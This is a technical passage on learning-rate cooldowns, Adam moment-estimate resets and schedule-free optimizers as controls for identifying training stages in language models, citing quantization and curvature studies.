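In practice, the jumps are rarely identical even when the schedule alone causes them, because the gradient noise and the overall size (norm) of the weights can change during training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the loss depends mainly on the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. When they matched this ratio between runs with very different learning rates, the loss curves typically differed by only a few thousandths.

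A constant learning rate doesn't guarantee a constant effective rate. If the norm of the weights grows by half between two branch points, the effective rate falls by a third, and the later branch has less noise to remove. Its smaller drop in loss wouldn't be evidence about structure. Logging the norm along the main run makes this easy to check.

The effect of a cooldown can also depend on the training task. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens, using eight versions of the training task, and then ran a cooldown for each version. In seven of them, the lowest loss changed by 0.017 or less. The eighth version replaced 15% of the input tokens at random and also trained the model to predict tokens up to five places ahead.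 Its lowest loss fell by 0.086, from 3.995 to 3.909.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues think the two objectives interfered with each other at the high learning rate and that the cooldown resolved the conflict. Their result shows that a normal jump measured on one training recipe is a poor predictor of the jump on another. It doesn't show how much the jump varies along one run, because it comes from separate runs whose cooldowns began at different points.

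### A stage in quantization error

Quantization stores a trained network's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory but usually makes predictions worse. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) used branches to find out why this damage grows during training. They define quantization error as the relative increase in loss, so an increase from 2.50 to 2.55 is an error of 2%.

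They began with public models. In SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model that Rofin and colleagues later used, the 4-bit error rose quickly at first, then stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate began to fall, the error rose sharply, by more than at any earlier point, while the ordinary loss improved. This change counts as a training stage under the definition used here.

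OLMo 2, a family of four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, gave a similar result under a different schedule. Its 3-bit error grew slowly during a long cosine decay and much faster during a short, steep linear decay at the end. However, OLMo 2's developers switched to higher-quality data for the final decay, so the error curves alone don't show whether the data or the schedule caused the faster growth.

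#### The branches

For a controlled test, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They used a WSD schedule with a peak learning rate of 0.003 and ran additional cooldowns at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens.

The quantization error rose slightly during the constant phase and jumped in every cooldown. It ended at a similar level after each cooldown, even though the last branch had trained on almost seven times as much data as the first. Two other quantization methods gave similar trends. The jumps were similar in size and started whenever the cooldown did, which points to the schedule as their trigger.

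The length of the cooldowns is unclear. The paper's appendix gives it as both 1,900 updates and 10% of the total duration, but 1,900 is only 1% of the full run's 190,000 updates. Each branch would use about 1 billion tokens at 1% and about 10 billion at 10%. The shorter length would make the case stronger, because the network would have very little time to learn anything else.

#### What happened to the data explanation

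Two 2024 studies, one by Kumar and colleagues and one by Ouyang and colleagues, concluded that training on more data makes quantization more damaging. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that neither study adequately separated the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the learning-rate schedule.

The effects of more data and a lower learning rate are easy to confuse when researchers compare checkpoints from one run with a decaying rate, because later checkpoints have both. Separate cosine runs of different lengths avoid that problem but may introduce another, because a longer run has more data and also spends far more time at low rates. A cosine schedule that ends at zero keeps the rate below a tenth of its peak for about the last 20% of the run, which is 2 billion tokens in a run of 10 billion and 20 billion in a run of 100 billion.

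To check, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models of two sizes on different amounts of data, under both kinds of schedule.

| Model | Error as data increased, cosine | Error as data increased, WSD |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | Rose noticeably | Rose more slowly |
| 160 million parameters | Rose noticeably | Stayed about level |

The cosine runs reproduced the earlier finding, so the earlier measurements were probably sound. The WSD runs show that most of the increase wasn't an unavoidable result of more data. The peak learning rate also mattered. In another comparison, peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave a similar loss before quantization, but quantization did less damage to the model trained at the higher rate.

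The data explanation may still hold in a weaker form, because the 70-million-parameter model's error grew even under WSD. For a given amount of data, this model had seen more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the larger one. More data may therefore increase the error once a model has seen many tokens for its size, but two model sizes are too few to show where that begins.

#### Why a cooldown makes weights fragile

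Quantization moves every weight slightly, so its effect depends on the curvature of the loss. If the shifts are random with mean zero and variance s², the expected rise in loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Tripling the trace triples the damage. Real rounding errors aren't fully random, so the formula is a guide rather than a prediction.

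Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace for the 160-million-parameter model. It was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly whenever the rate fell, much like the quantization error. The largest curvature also rose early in the constant phase, but the others stayed low. During the decay, all 25 of the largest curvatures increased.

Here the curvature rose in cooldowns from several points on the same run. This is much better evidence that a cooldown raises curvature than Rofin and colleagues obtained from SmolLM3, where a short controlled test with new data found no rise. The link from curvature to quantization error is still a hypothesis, because the two changed together and nobody varied one while holding the other fixed.

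Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues directly tested one competing explanation, that the growth in gradients often seen near the end of training makes the weights more fragile. They compared AdamW with AdamC, a variant designed to prevent this growth. AdamC reduced the spike in the gradients, but the quantization error was almost identical.

The result also matters for stages that researchers date using the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that, in the Pythia models, LLC estimates closely track how well a network withstands quantization and other compression. If that relationship also holds during a cooldown, the LLC should rise there too, and the plateau procedure would place a boundary near the start of the cooldown in every branch. Estimating the LLC along two or three branches would test this. Until someone checks, an LLC boundary that coincides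 with a cooldown is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

### Choosing the cooldown

Engineers choose a cooldown to get the lowest final loss. A cooldown used as a control should be long enough for the noise to fade but short enough that the network learns little else.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that, for a language model with 124 million parameters, the benefit of a longer cooldown levelled off at about 20% of the run. In a longer run of 200,000 updates, a cooldown of 10,000 updates, or 5%, almost matched a cosine schedule. The number of cooldown updates may therefore matter more than their percentage of the run.

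These figures don't carry over to every network. Belloni and colleagues' image classifier needed a cooldown of at least 35% of the run to match a cosine schedule. Before the main training of LLM-jp-4, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues tested different cooldowns on a smaller stand-in model. In runs of up to 500,000 updates, every increase in cooldown length they tried improved performance. Cooldown length also mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or at the usual minimum for cosine.

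#### Shape

The standard alternative to a linear cooldown is the 1−sqrt shape. For a run of N updates whose last N_d updates are the cooldown, the rate at update n of the cooldown is

$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\max}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{n-(N-N_d)}{N_d}}\right)$$

A 1−sqrt cooldown halves the learning rate a quarter of the way through, while a linear cooldown takes until halfway. In the 200,000-update run, with a cooldown branched off every 20,000 updates, 1−sqrt gave a lower loss than linear decay, and its advantage grew as training continued.

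Dremov and colleagues compared several cooldown shapes from one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model. They trained at a constant learning rate for 26,400 updates, then cooled down for another 6,600. The table gives the learning rate as a share of its peak, where x is the fraction of the cooldown completed. The last column compares the accumulated rate with that of training at the peak for the same time.

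| Shape | Formula | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Accumulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 − x² | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 67% |
| Linear | 1 − x | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Cosine | (1 + cos πx)/2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Lowered linear | 0.7(1 − x) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1−sqrt | 1 − √x | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 33% |

For each shape, they trained several models on the same data in different orders and averaged the models' weights. They split the loss into bias and variance. The bias is how much worse the averaged model is than a reference made from longer training runs. The variance is how much worse the individual models are, on average, than the averaged model. Shapes that keep the rate high explore more, so they have low bias but high variance, and shapes that lower it early have the reverse.

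The 1−sqrt and lowered linear shapes had the best totals, and the lowered linear one did slightly better in a direct comparison. Although the curves differ, both average about a third of the full learning rate over the cooldown. This may be why they perform alike, and the square root itself is probably not important.

All branches in an equal-jump test should use the same cooldown shape, because the shape affects the final loss. Varying the shape at a single checkpoint is a useful extra test. Dremov and colleagues found that the loss closely followed the shape of the learning rate. If a marker moves when the rate reaches half its peak, then in an 8-billion-token cooldown it should move after 4 billion tokens with the linear shape and after 2 billion with 1−sqrt. If it moves at the same token count under both, the current learning rate is a poor explanation for the timing.

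#### Adam's β₂

Dremov and colleagues also varied Adam's averaging parameters, β₁ and β₂, during the cooldown. Their defaults were 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 for β₂, and this β₂ averages the squared gradient over about 20 updates. Raising them to about 0.97 and 0.985 helped so much that the worst cooldown shape nearly matched the best shape run with the defaults. Raising β₂ alone also helped, and surprisingly high values tended to work best.

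The benefit of a higher β₂ may be specific to cooldowns or to validation loss. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99 throughout a cosine run and found no consistent gain on their benchmarks.

The safest choice is to keep β₂ at the main run's value in each branch. Raising β₂ at the branch point changes the optimizer and the schedule together, and the improvement from the higher β₂ could be as large as the difference between two cooldown shapes. If there is a good reason to change β₂, one more branch should change only β₂ and keep the learning rate constant.

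### When the cooldown itself forms the structure

A branch is still training, so it can learn something new. The last cooldown in the cost example processes 16.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, so a whole mechanism could develop during that cooldown. The lower learning rate may also let structure form that the main run's high rate prevents. The step would then appear in the branches before it appears in the main run, just as it would for a hidden skill.

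Existing measurements inside cooldowns don't establish how often this happens. Dremov and colleagues trained a linear predictor on each layer's output every 1,000 updates during a cooldown. The predictions improved as the cooldown went on, most in the final layers. Either new features or fading noise in existing ones could cause this. Repeating the measurement on the main run would at least show how much improvement comes from extra training alone.

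Varying the length of the cooldown from one checkpoint gives a more direct test. Suppose three linear cooldowns last 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens. If noise hides a skill until the learning rate falls to 30% of its peak, the marker should move when the rate reaches 30% in all three. Alternatively, the structure may start to form only when the rate is below half its peak, and then need as much accumulated learning rate as 0.4 billion tokens at the peak rate would give. The two explanations predict different onsets, counted in tokens from the branch point.

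| Cooldown length | Onset if the skill was hidden | Onset if the cooldown forms the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | 1.4 billion, at 30% of the peak rate | None |
| 4 billion | 2.8 billion, at 30% | 3.1 billion, at 22% |
| 8 billion | 5.6 billion, at 30% | 4.9 billion, at 39% |

The most obvious difference is that the onset is missing in the shortest cooldown. This isn't decisive, because a short cooldown can also fail to reveal something the network has already learned. Noise takes time to fade, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

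For example, Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter language model with and without weight decay, keeping the peak learning rate and the total number of updates the same. The model with weight decay still had the higher loss at the end when the cooldown took up the last 10% of the run, but its loss fell below the other model's when the cooldown took up the last 30%.

They explain this as an early gain that was hidden by noise. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, so the effective learning rate stays higher, which speeds up learning but also adds noise. The short cooldown ended before enough of that noise had faded. This fits their formula for the loss, which predicted the reversal. But the longer cooldown also gave the model three times as long to train at a reduced rate, so the experiment doesn't rule out extra learning during that time. They also tracked only the loss,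 so the experiment can't show when any particular mechanism formed.

The timing of the onset in the longer cooldowns is therefore better evidence than its absence in the shortest one. A full step in a very short cooldown is better still. If the branch from 28 billion tokens reaches its final score after a linear cooldown of 0.5 billion, its weights have had the equivalent of 0.25 billion tokens of training at the full learning rate to change. That is less than 1% of the training before the cooldown, so most of the structure was probably there already.

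## Resetting Adam's moment estimates

A cooldown branch inherits Adam's moment estimates along with the weights. If a marker moves soon after the branch point, you can't tell from the branch whether the weights or the moment estimates caused the change. The moment estimates are a plausible cause. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Adam's second moment estimate can cause loss spikes by itself.

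To test whether a stage depends on Adam's moment estimates, a researcher makes two copies of a checkpoint, resets the estimates in one, and trains both on the same batches. If the stage starts at the same step in both, it depends on the weights rather than the estimates. If it starts at a different step or disappears in the reset copy, the estimates may matter, but the reset may also have disturbed the training.

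### What each reset does to the next update

A researcher can erase the first moment estimate m, the second moment estimate v, or both. The step counter, which Adam uses for bias correction, can keep its old value or restart from zero. The table gives the size of the next step at the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, for a weight that has trained for a long time with a steady gradient. The normal step for such a weight equals the learning rate η.

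| Erased | Next step, old counter | Next step, new counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | η | 0.32η |
| m only | 0.1η | 0.03η |
| v only | 32η | 10η |
| Both | 3.2η | η |

A full reset with a new counter puts Adam back at its first update, when bias correction makes the step η. With an old counter the correction does almost nothing. For a gradient g, the two cases with large steps are

$$\text{both erased: } \frac{0.1\,g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2 \qquad\qquad \text{only } v \text{ erased: } \frac{g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 32$$

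The step can exceed the second figure. For example, it is about 290η if the current gradient is a tenth of the stored m.

Resetting both averages but keeping the old step counter also makes the steps grow before they shrink, because m recovers much faster than v. With a steady gradient, the step reaches about 6.6η on the 12th update and is still 3.2η on the 100th. If the loss jumps and then settles over those updates, a researcher could easily mistake this for the stage under test. It is easy to keep the old counter by accident in PyTorch, because deleting a weight's stored state clears the counter but overwriting the two averages with zeros does not.

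The danger is much smaller at β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models. Resetting both moment estimates while keeping the old step counter then gives a first step of 0.45η, and later steps peak at about 1.1η.

Even a full reset that also restarts the step counter makes updates temporarily larger when gradients are noisy. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, positive and negative values cancel in m, so m is typically only 0.23 times the gradients' usual size and the weight moves by about 0.23η per update. On the first update after the reset, every weight in the network moves by η, which is more than four times as far. The excess mostly fades within 20 updates, but it is a good reason to restart at a low learning rate.

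### How long the old gradients matter

After n updates, a fraction βⁿ of an old moment estimate remains. For the second moment, at β₂ = 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000 updates and 1% after 4,600. At β₂ = 0.95, 36% remains after 20 updates and 1% after 90. The first moment decays faster at the usual β₁ of 0.9, with 1% left after 44 updates.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated how a gradient spike affects Adam's moment estimates in *SPAM*, using random gradients that averaged 0.1 and a single spike of 10. The first moment took about 50 updates to recover, while the second was still affected when the simulation ended, 170 updates after the spike.

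Adam's old moment estimates can't by themselves sustain a transition that lasts much longer than the optimizer's memory. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, induction heads formed between updates 8,500 and 17,000. By update 17,000, the v from update 8,500 made up only 0.02% of the current estimate. The old estimates could still have helped start the transition, because a weight that moves differently during the first few hundred updates doesn't necessarily return to the path it would otherwise have taken.

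### The runs to compare

Suppose the weight in the earlier example has its gradient suddenly become ten times smaller at update 10,000 of a run with a constant learning rate. The weight moves slowly until v shrinks to match the smaller gradient. A marker begins to move at update 13,500, by which time the weight has travelled as far as it would in 900 full-sized steps. The plateau could have occurred because the marker depended on this weight, or because it depended on a different mechanism that develops at its own pace.

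The researcher starts two branches from update 10,500, one with a full reset and one without, and raises the learning rate from zero over the first 150 updates in both. A second pair of branches from update 6,000 shows what a reset does when no stage is near.

| Branch | Onset if stale v caused the plateau | Onset if another mechanism caused it |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,500, state kept | About 13,500 | About 13,500 |
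| From 10,500, state reset | About 11,400 | About 13,500 |
| From 6,000, state kept | About 13,500 | About 13,500 |
| From 6,000, state reset | About 13,500 | About 13,500 |

The early reset does not change the onset because Adam rebuilds v before the gradient falls. If the marker jumps soon after update 6,000 in the reset branch only, the reset can produce the jump, so a similar jump after update 10,500 is weak evidence about the stage. Repeating each branch with two or three data orders would show how much the onset varies by chance.

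Both branches in a pair need the renewed warmup because changing the learning rate has effects of its own. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) raised the rate again on finished models and found that the loss got worse and did not recover, even on the original dataset. In a reset test, the rate should therefore return only to its value at the checkpoint, not to the original peak. The schedule's step counter must also continue from the checkpoint, because restarting it along with Adam's would change two things at once.

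### Swapping the estimates instead of erasing them

Another way to avoid the artificial steps is to replace the moment estimates with real ones from a related run. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) did this with pairs of networks that had trained along different routes from the same checkpoint. The study swapped m or v within each pair while keeping each network's weights and step count, then measured how strongly the networks responded to ten more updates.

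Across 40 seeds, swapping m hardly changed the difference in response between the routes. Swapping v changed it from +0.197 to −0.127, so the more responsive network became the less responsive one. In another experiment, a full reset brought the difference to within 0.01 of zero. The stored v can therefore alter what a network does next, at least over ten updates.

The first moment seems to matter more in other settings. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) examined how small language models pick up traits, such as a preference for owls, from training data that seems unrelated. Transplanting the weights and m, without v, reproduced the outcome of the full run in all 15 combinations of seed and trait. Because either estimate can be the important one, m and v are worth testing separately once a full reset has shown an effect.

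*Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) calculates how a small change at one update would affect later ones, then repeats the calculation without the part that passes through Adam's moments. Because the training run itself is unchanged, no oversized step occurs. The method suits small changes over short periods, so it would be a poor guide to a stage that lasts thousands of updates.

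### Resets in reinforcement learning

Much of the early evidence on resets comes from agents that learn to play Atari games. These agents train a network to match targets computed by a frozen copy of that network. They typically replace the copy every 8,000 updates, which abruptly changes the loss.

Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach argued in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) that the old moment estimates are of little use after a replacement. Over 12 games, the cosine similarity between m and the current gradient averaged 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Erasing both moments and the counter at each replacement often improved the agent's scores. Resetting also helped with RMSProp, which stores only the squared-gradient average, so stale momentum can't be the whole explanation.

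They also tried resets at random times, with the same average frequency. These helped too, but less than resets timed to the replacements. So some of the benefit came from resetting itself, and without the random resets we would have wrongly attributed that part to the timing. A reset far from a suspected stage provides the same kind of control.

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Adam on Local Time*. They tested the methods on ten Atari games, tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

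| Reset when the target changes | Score relative to humans |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Both moments and the counter | 23.5% |
| Counter only | 65.7% |

Full resets also did worse than ordinary Adam on the games that Asadi and colleagues used, even though the scores with resets roughly matched theirs. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from how well the agent without resets performed. A badly tuned baseline can make resets look more important than they are.

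Ellis and colleagues also prove that Adam can take the same large step without a reset. If a steady gradient suddenly becomes many times larger, Adam's next step is about 3.2η at the default settings. Restarting only the step counter prevents this by temporarily making the steps smaller. For attribution, this is closer to a brief cut in the learning rate than to a test of the optimizer's memory, because it leaves m and v unchanged.

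### Resets in language-model pretraining

The clearest case of a reset creating an event is in sparse training, where only some of a network's weights are active. Some weights are periodically deactivated and others activated, and the newly active ones start with empty moment estimates but an old step counter. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports loss spikes after these changes in a 240-million-parameter language model.

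Dropping connections without adding any caused no spikes. Keeping Adam's estimates for the reactivated weights substantially shrank the spikes or eliminated them. The missing estimates, rather than the change in connections, were therefore the main cause. Restarting each new weight's counter and gradually raising its learning rate also suppressed the spikes.

A network can train well even when Adam's moment estimates are reset regularly. Huang and colleagues' optimizer, SPAM, erases both moments every 500 updates and follows each reset with a 150-update warmup. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it reduced perplexity (the exponential of the loss) to 14.66, compared with 16.13 for ordinary Adam. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 16.52 to 13.97 with a later version of SPAM. Both versions also limit unusually large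 gradients, so neither comparison isolates the effect of resetting.

Huang and colleagues varied the warmup and the reset interval separately in a 130-million-parameter model. Performance dropped sharply without a warmup and was best with a warmup of about 150 updates, so 150 is a sensible starting point for a reset test. Shortening the reset interval from 2,500 updates to 500 improved performance, but resetting more often than that made it worse.

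The second finding is hard to interpret because frequent resets also lower the average learning rate. At an interval of 500 updates, the repeated warmups lower it by about 15%. At an interval of 50, the shortest tested, a 150-update warmup never finishes, and the rate averages only about 9% of its normal value. The poor results at short intervals may therefore have little to do with lost gradient history. A researcher who resets repeatedly during a suspected stage should give the run without resets the same warmups.

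Restoring old estimates can also be worse than starting from none. *MISA* (2025) describes a method that trains a few parts of a network at a time and discards their optimizer state when it switches to others. Saving the state and restoring it when a part became active again gave a clearly higher perplexity in pretraining, but made no significant difference in fine-tuning. The paper gives no firm explanation, but the restored estimates may have been out of date because the network had changed since they were saved. If so, swapping estimates between distant checkpoints carries the same risk.

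### Starting from a checkpoint without optimizer state

Public language model checkpoints rarely include Adam's moment estimates, so anyone who branches from one usually has to start with a full reset. Comparing a cooldown branch with a constant-rate branch can still be fair if both start with the estimates at zero, but neither branch exactly continues the original run.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compared continued training with and without the old optimizer state. Both runs started from a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, warmed up the learning rate again, and trained on another 40 billion tokens from a new dataset. Their losses differed slightly at first, then became so similar that the remaining gap could be due to chance. This is unsurprising because the runs used a β₂ of 0.95, at which 99% of the old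 second-moment estimate is gone after 90 updates. The experiment tracked only the loss, so a structural marker could still have changed at different times in the two runs.

A simple precaution is to train at the checkpoint's learning rate until Adam has rebuilt its estimates, and only then start the cooldown. This takes about 100 updates at β₂ = 0.95 and nearly 5,000 at 0.999. When the full state takes too much storage, it is also possible to save only part of it. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a study of training on machines that repeatedly lose power, compares erasing the momentum, keeping it and shrinking it according to the length of the interruption. A reset test could similarly compare keeping different fractions of the momentum. If stored momentum drives a stage, keeping half of it should have a smaller effect than keeping all of it.

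The form of the saved weights can also affect the result. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, multiplied some weight matrices in a 124-million-parameter model and divided the matrices paired with them by the same factors, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The loss at the restart was almost the same, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher because Adam's steps didn't scale with the weights. Checkpoints that make identical predictions can therefore train differently, so every branch should load the weights in the same form.

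### Using a reset to attribute a stage

No published study appears to have used resets to test whether a training stage came from the optimizer's state or from the weights, so the method's reliability for this purpose is unknown.

The closest published test concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. Before either of two networks had grokked, Truong combined the overall size of one's weights with the direction of the other's, then continued training. In all 40 combinations, the combined network developed the same internal solution as the network that had supplied the direction.

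Most of these runs started with a reset optimizer, so the result could have depended on the missing moment estimates. Truong therefore repeated the test with moment estimates copied from the original networks and got the same result. This is good evidence that the weights determined which solution emerged, but the optimizer's state could still affect when grokking begins.

The boundary at update 900 in Hoogland and colleagues' language model would be a good first case because it may reflect the memory length of Adam's second moment estimate. After a full reset at update 500, the estimate would not have 900 updates of history until update 1,400. If the boundary stayed near update 900 in the branches with and without the reset, the length of that history would be a poor explanation for it.

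## Training without decay: schedule-free optimizers and averaged weights

Noise in a run with a constant learning rate can hide what the network has learned, and a cooldown can itself cause changes. Averaging the weights from many updates cancels much of the noise while the learning rate stays constant. A schedule-free optimizer does this during training, and a researcher can average saved checkpoints afterwards.

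### The three sequences

Defazio and colleagues introduced schedule-free training in 2024. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, describes it using three versions of the weights. The optimizer takes its steps on z, keeps a running average of z in x, and computes gradients at y, a mixture of the two:

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,z_t + \beta\,x_t$$

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \gamma\,\Delta_t$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + c_{t+1}\,(z_{t+1} - x_t)$$

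Here γ is the learning rate, and Δ is the step direction computed from the gradient at y. After warmup, c is close to one over the number of updates, which makes x a plain average of every z so far. Suppose β is 0.95 and a weight has z = 1 and x = 0.6 near update 100. The optimizer computes the gradient at y = 0.62. If the step lowers z to 0.998, x rises to about 0.604.

In schedule-free AdamW, Δ is the gradient divided by the square root of Adam's second moment estimate, plus weight decay. The original version has no first moment estimate, and papers reuse the name β₁ for the mixing weight β. A schedule-free run therefore differs from an AdamW run in its optimizer as well as its schedule.

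The method removes the planned decay, so engineers don't have to fix the length of the run in advance. They still have to choose a learning rate, and Defazio recommends a warmup. The averaging rule also acts like a decay. A step added to z at update s is present only in later values of z, so at update T, x contains a fraction 1 − s/T of it. At update 10,000, x contains 75% of a step from update 2,500 but only 10% of one from update 9,000, the same fractions as after a linear decay over the whole run. By update 20,000, the share of the step from update 9,000 has risen to 55%. At every point, x resembles the end of a linear decay, but no decay begins at any particular update, so a jump in a marker can't coincide with the start of one.

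The equations also show how y can make fast progress with little noise. With β at 0.95, a new step moves y only 5% as far as it moves z. If the steps keep pointing the same way, x moves at half the speed of z, so y moves at about 52% of z's speed. At a learning rate of 0.002, the effective rate for y is therefore 0.0001 for a single gradient and about 0.001 for steps in a consistent direction.

### Checking that a decay no longer helps

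The control works only if the averaging removes the noise that a cooldown would remove. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the River* by training a 124-million-parameter language model for 5,000 updates, on about 2.5 billion tokens from a 6-billion-token dataset. Both optimizers warmed up the learning rate over the first 5% of the run and then held it constant, with settings chosen by grid search.

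| | AdamW | Schedule-free AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| β₁ | 0.9 (first moment) | 0.95 (mixing weight) |
| β₂ | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Effect of a decay from saved checkpoints | Loss fell sharply | Almost none |

Song and colleagues ran decay phases from checkpoints throughout both runs. In one test, they switched to AdamW and lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.0001 to zero, starting that low so that the model would make little further progress while the noise faded. In the river-valley account, the schedule-free weights were already close to the river. A second model trained on a different dataset gave the same result.

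The result depended on β₁. When they lowered it to 0.1 or 0.5, the decay phase again reduced the loss sharply. They also note that *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reported poor results at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, with the loss rising late in training.

A researcher can use the same test to check a schedule-free control by loading x into AdamW at several checkpoints, lowering the rate from 0.0001 to zero over 200 updates, and measuring the loss and the marker before and after. This adds only 0.01 to the accumulated learning rate, as much as ten updates at 0.001, so the model has little chance to learn anything new. To find out whether 200 updates are enough to remove noise, the researcher can run the same decay from a constant-rate AdamW checkpoint.

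Here are some invented results for runs whose loss varies by about 0.003 between seeds.

| Run | Loss before the decay | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, constant rate | 3.300 | 3.220 |
| Schedule-free, β₁ = 0.95 | 3.215 | 3.213 |
| Schedule-free, β₁ = 0.5 | 3.280 | 3.225 |

The run with β₁ at 0.95 passes, but the one at 0.5 fails, so noise may be hiding a change in any marker that stays flat in the failed run. The marker needs its own check because Song and colleagues measured the loss, and one attention head could change a lot while the loss changes little.

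The check also applies only to the batch size used. With batches of 2 million tokens instead of 0.5 million, the original schedule-free method did worse than AdamW with a cosine schedule. Defazio found a similar weakness in a 120-million-parameter model and fixed it by restoring Adam's first moment.

#### Schedules that remain

The effective learning rate can still drift because it rises as the weights shrink. An average of weight vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors, and Defazio saw the norm of the averaged weights fall by roughly half before it settled. Smaller weights also produce larger gradients. In one schedule-free run with weight decay of 0.05, the gradient norm more than doubled. With weight decay of 0.002, it was much steadier, but the weights kept growing. The overlay for a schedule-free run should therefore include both the weight norm and the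 gradient norm.

ScheduleFree+, Defazio's improved version, is a poor constant-rate control because it sets the step size automatically from the loss and the gradients, and this step size falls during training. In long runs it also raises β gradually. Defazio also delays averaging at the start of training, which improves the final loss but produces a hump in the loss curve when averaging begins. A researcher who didn't know about the delay could mistake the hump for a training stage. These changes help the method compete with tuned schedules in models with up to a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, but the original version with a fixed γ is easier to interpret.

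### Which weights to measure

Defazio recommends evaluating x, which usually has the lowest loss. But x averages z over the whole run, which makes it harder to date a stage. Suppose one weight in z jumps from 0 to 1 at update 10,000 and stays there. At update 20,000, half of the values in the average come from before the jump, so the weight is only 0.5 in x. A marker measured on x could therefore seem to change slowly and thousands of updates late.

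The example treats z as given, but in a real run z depends on gradients computed at y. If y hasn't reached the new solution, the gradients keep pushing z toward it, and z can overshoot and pull the average along faster. At the opposite extreme, y itself jumps at update 10,000 and stays there. Song and colleagues show that x is also a weighted average of past values of y. With β at 0.95, their formula implies that values from before update s carry about (s/T)²⁰ of the weight, so x catches up with y quickly.

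| Update | x, if z jumps | y, if z jumps | x, if y jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 5% | 10% | 62% |
| 11,000 | 9% | 14% | 85% |
| 12,500 | 20% | 24% | 99% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 53% | 100% |

A real run probably falls between these extremes. The percentages describe the weights, and a marker may not change in proportion to them. An attention head might show no pattern until its weights are 80% of the way to their new values and then change abruptly. The onset in x would then look sudden but still be late.

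Measuring the marker on both x and y takes little extra work, because y can be calculated from saved copies of x and z. If y changes first and x follows, averaging probably caused the delay, and y gives the better date. If x changes but y doesn't, the extra noise in y may be hiding the structure. A loss that stays higher at x than at y suggests that β is too low. Song and colleagues saw this at β₁ = 0.1 and 0.5, where x still gave too much weight to early updates.

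Agreement between x and y is weaker evidence about timing, because y is 95% x and can be almost as late as x. Song and colleagues propose a version of the method that can shorten the delay by multiplying c by (1 − β)C, where C is a new constant. The average then depends on C rather than β. At C = 200, x would cover half the distance within about 35 updates of a jump in y, compared with about 350 in the original method at β = 0.95. This setting also gave a lower loss in their experiments.

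Curvature is no better a marker in a schedule-free run than in a constant-rate AdamW run. For schedule-free gradient descent, Song and colleagues prove that the limit of stability is 2/((1 − β)γ), which is 20 times the usual limit when β is 0.95. In a small image classifier that used all 5,000 of its training images for every update, the curvature at y settled near this limit. A difference in curvature between a schedule-free run and an ordinary one is therefore weak evidence of what either network learned.

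### Averaging checkpoints from a constant-rate run

Averaging saved checkpoints requires no new training run. It also leaves the original run unchanged, whereas a schedule-free optimizer computes its gradients at different weights and so trains a different network.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how such an average imitates a decay. Take five checkpoints and average them equally. All the updates between the first and second checkpoints are present in four of the five, so they count for 80%. Updates in the next three intervals count for 60%, 40% and 20%. In general, if checkpoint j has weight c_j, the updates just before checkpoint i count for

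$$w_i = \sum_{j \ge i} c_j$$

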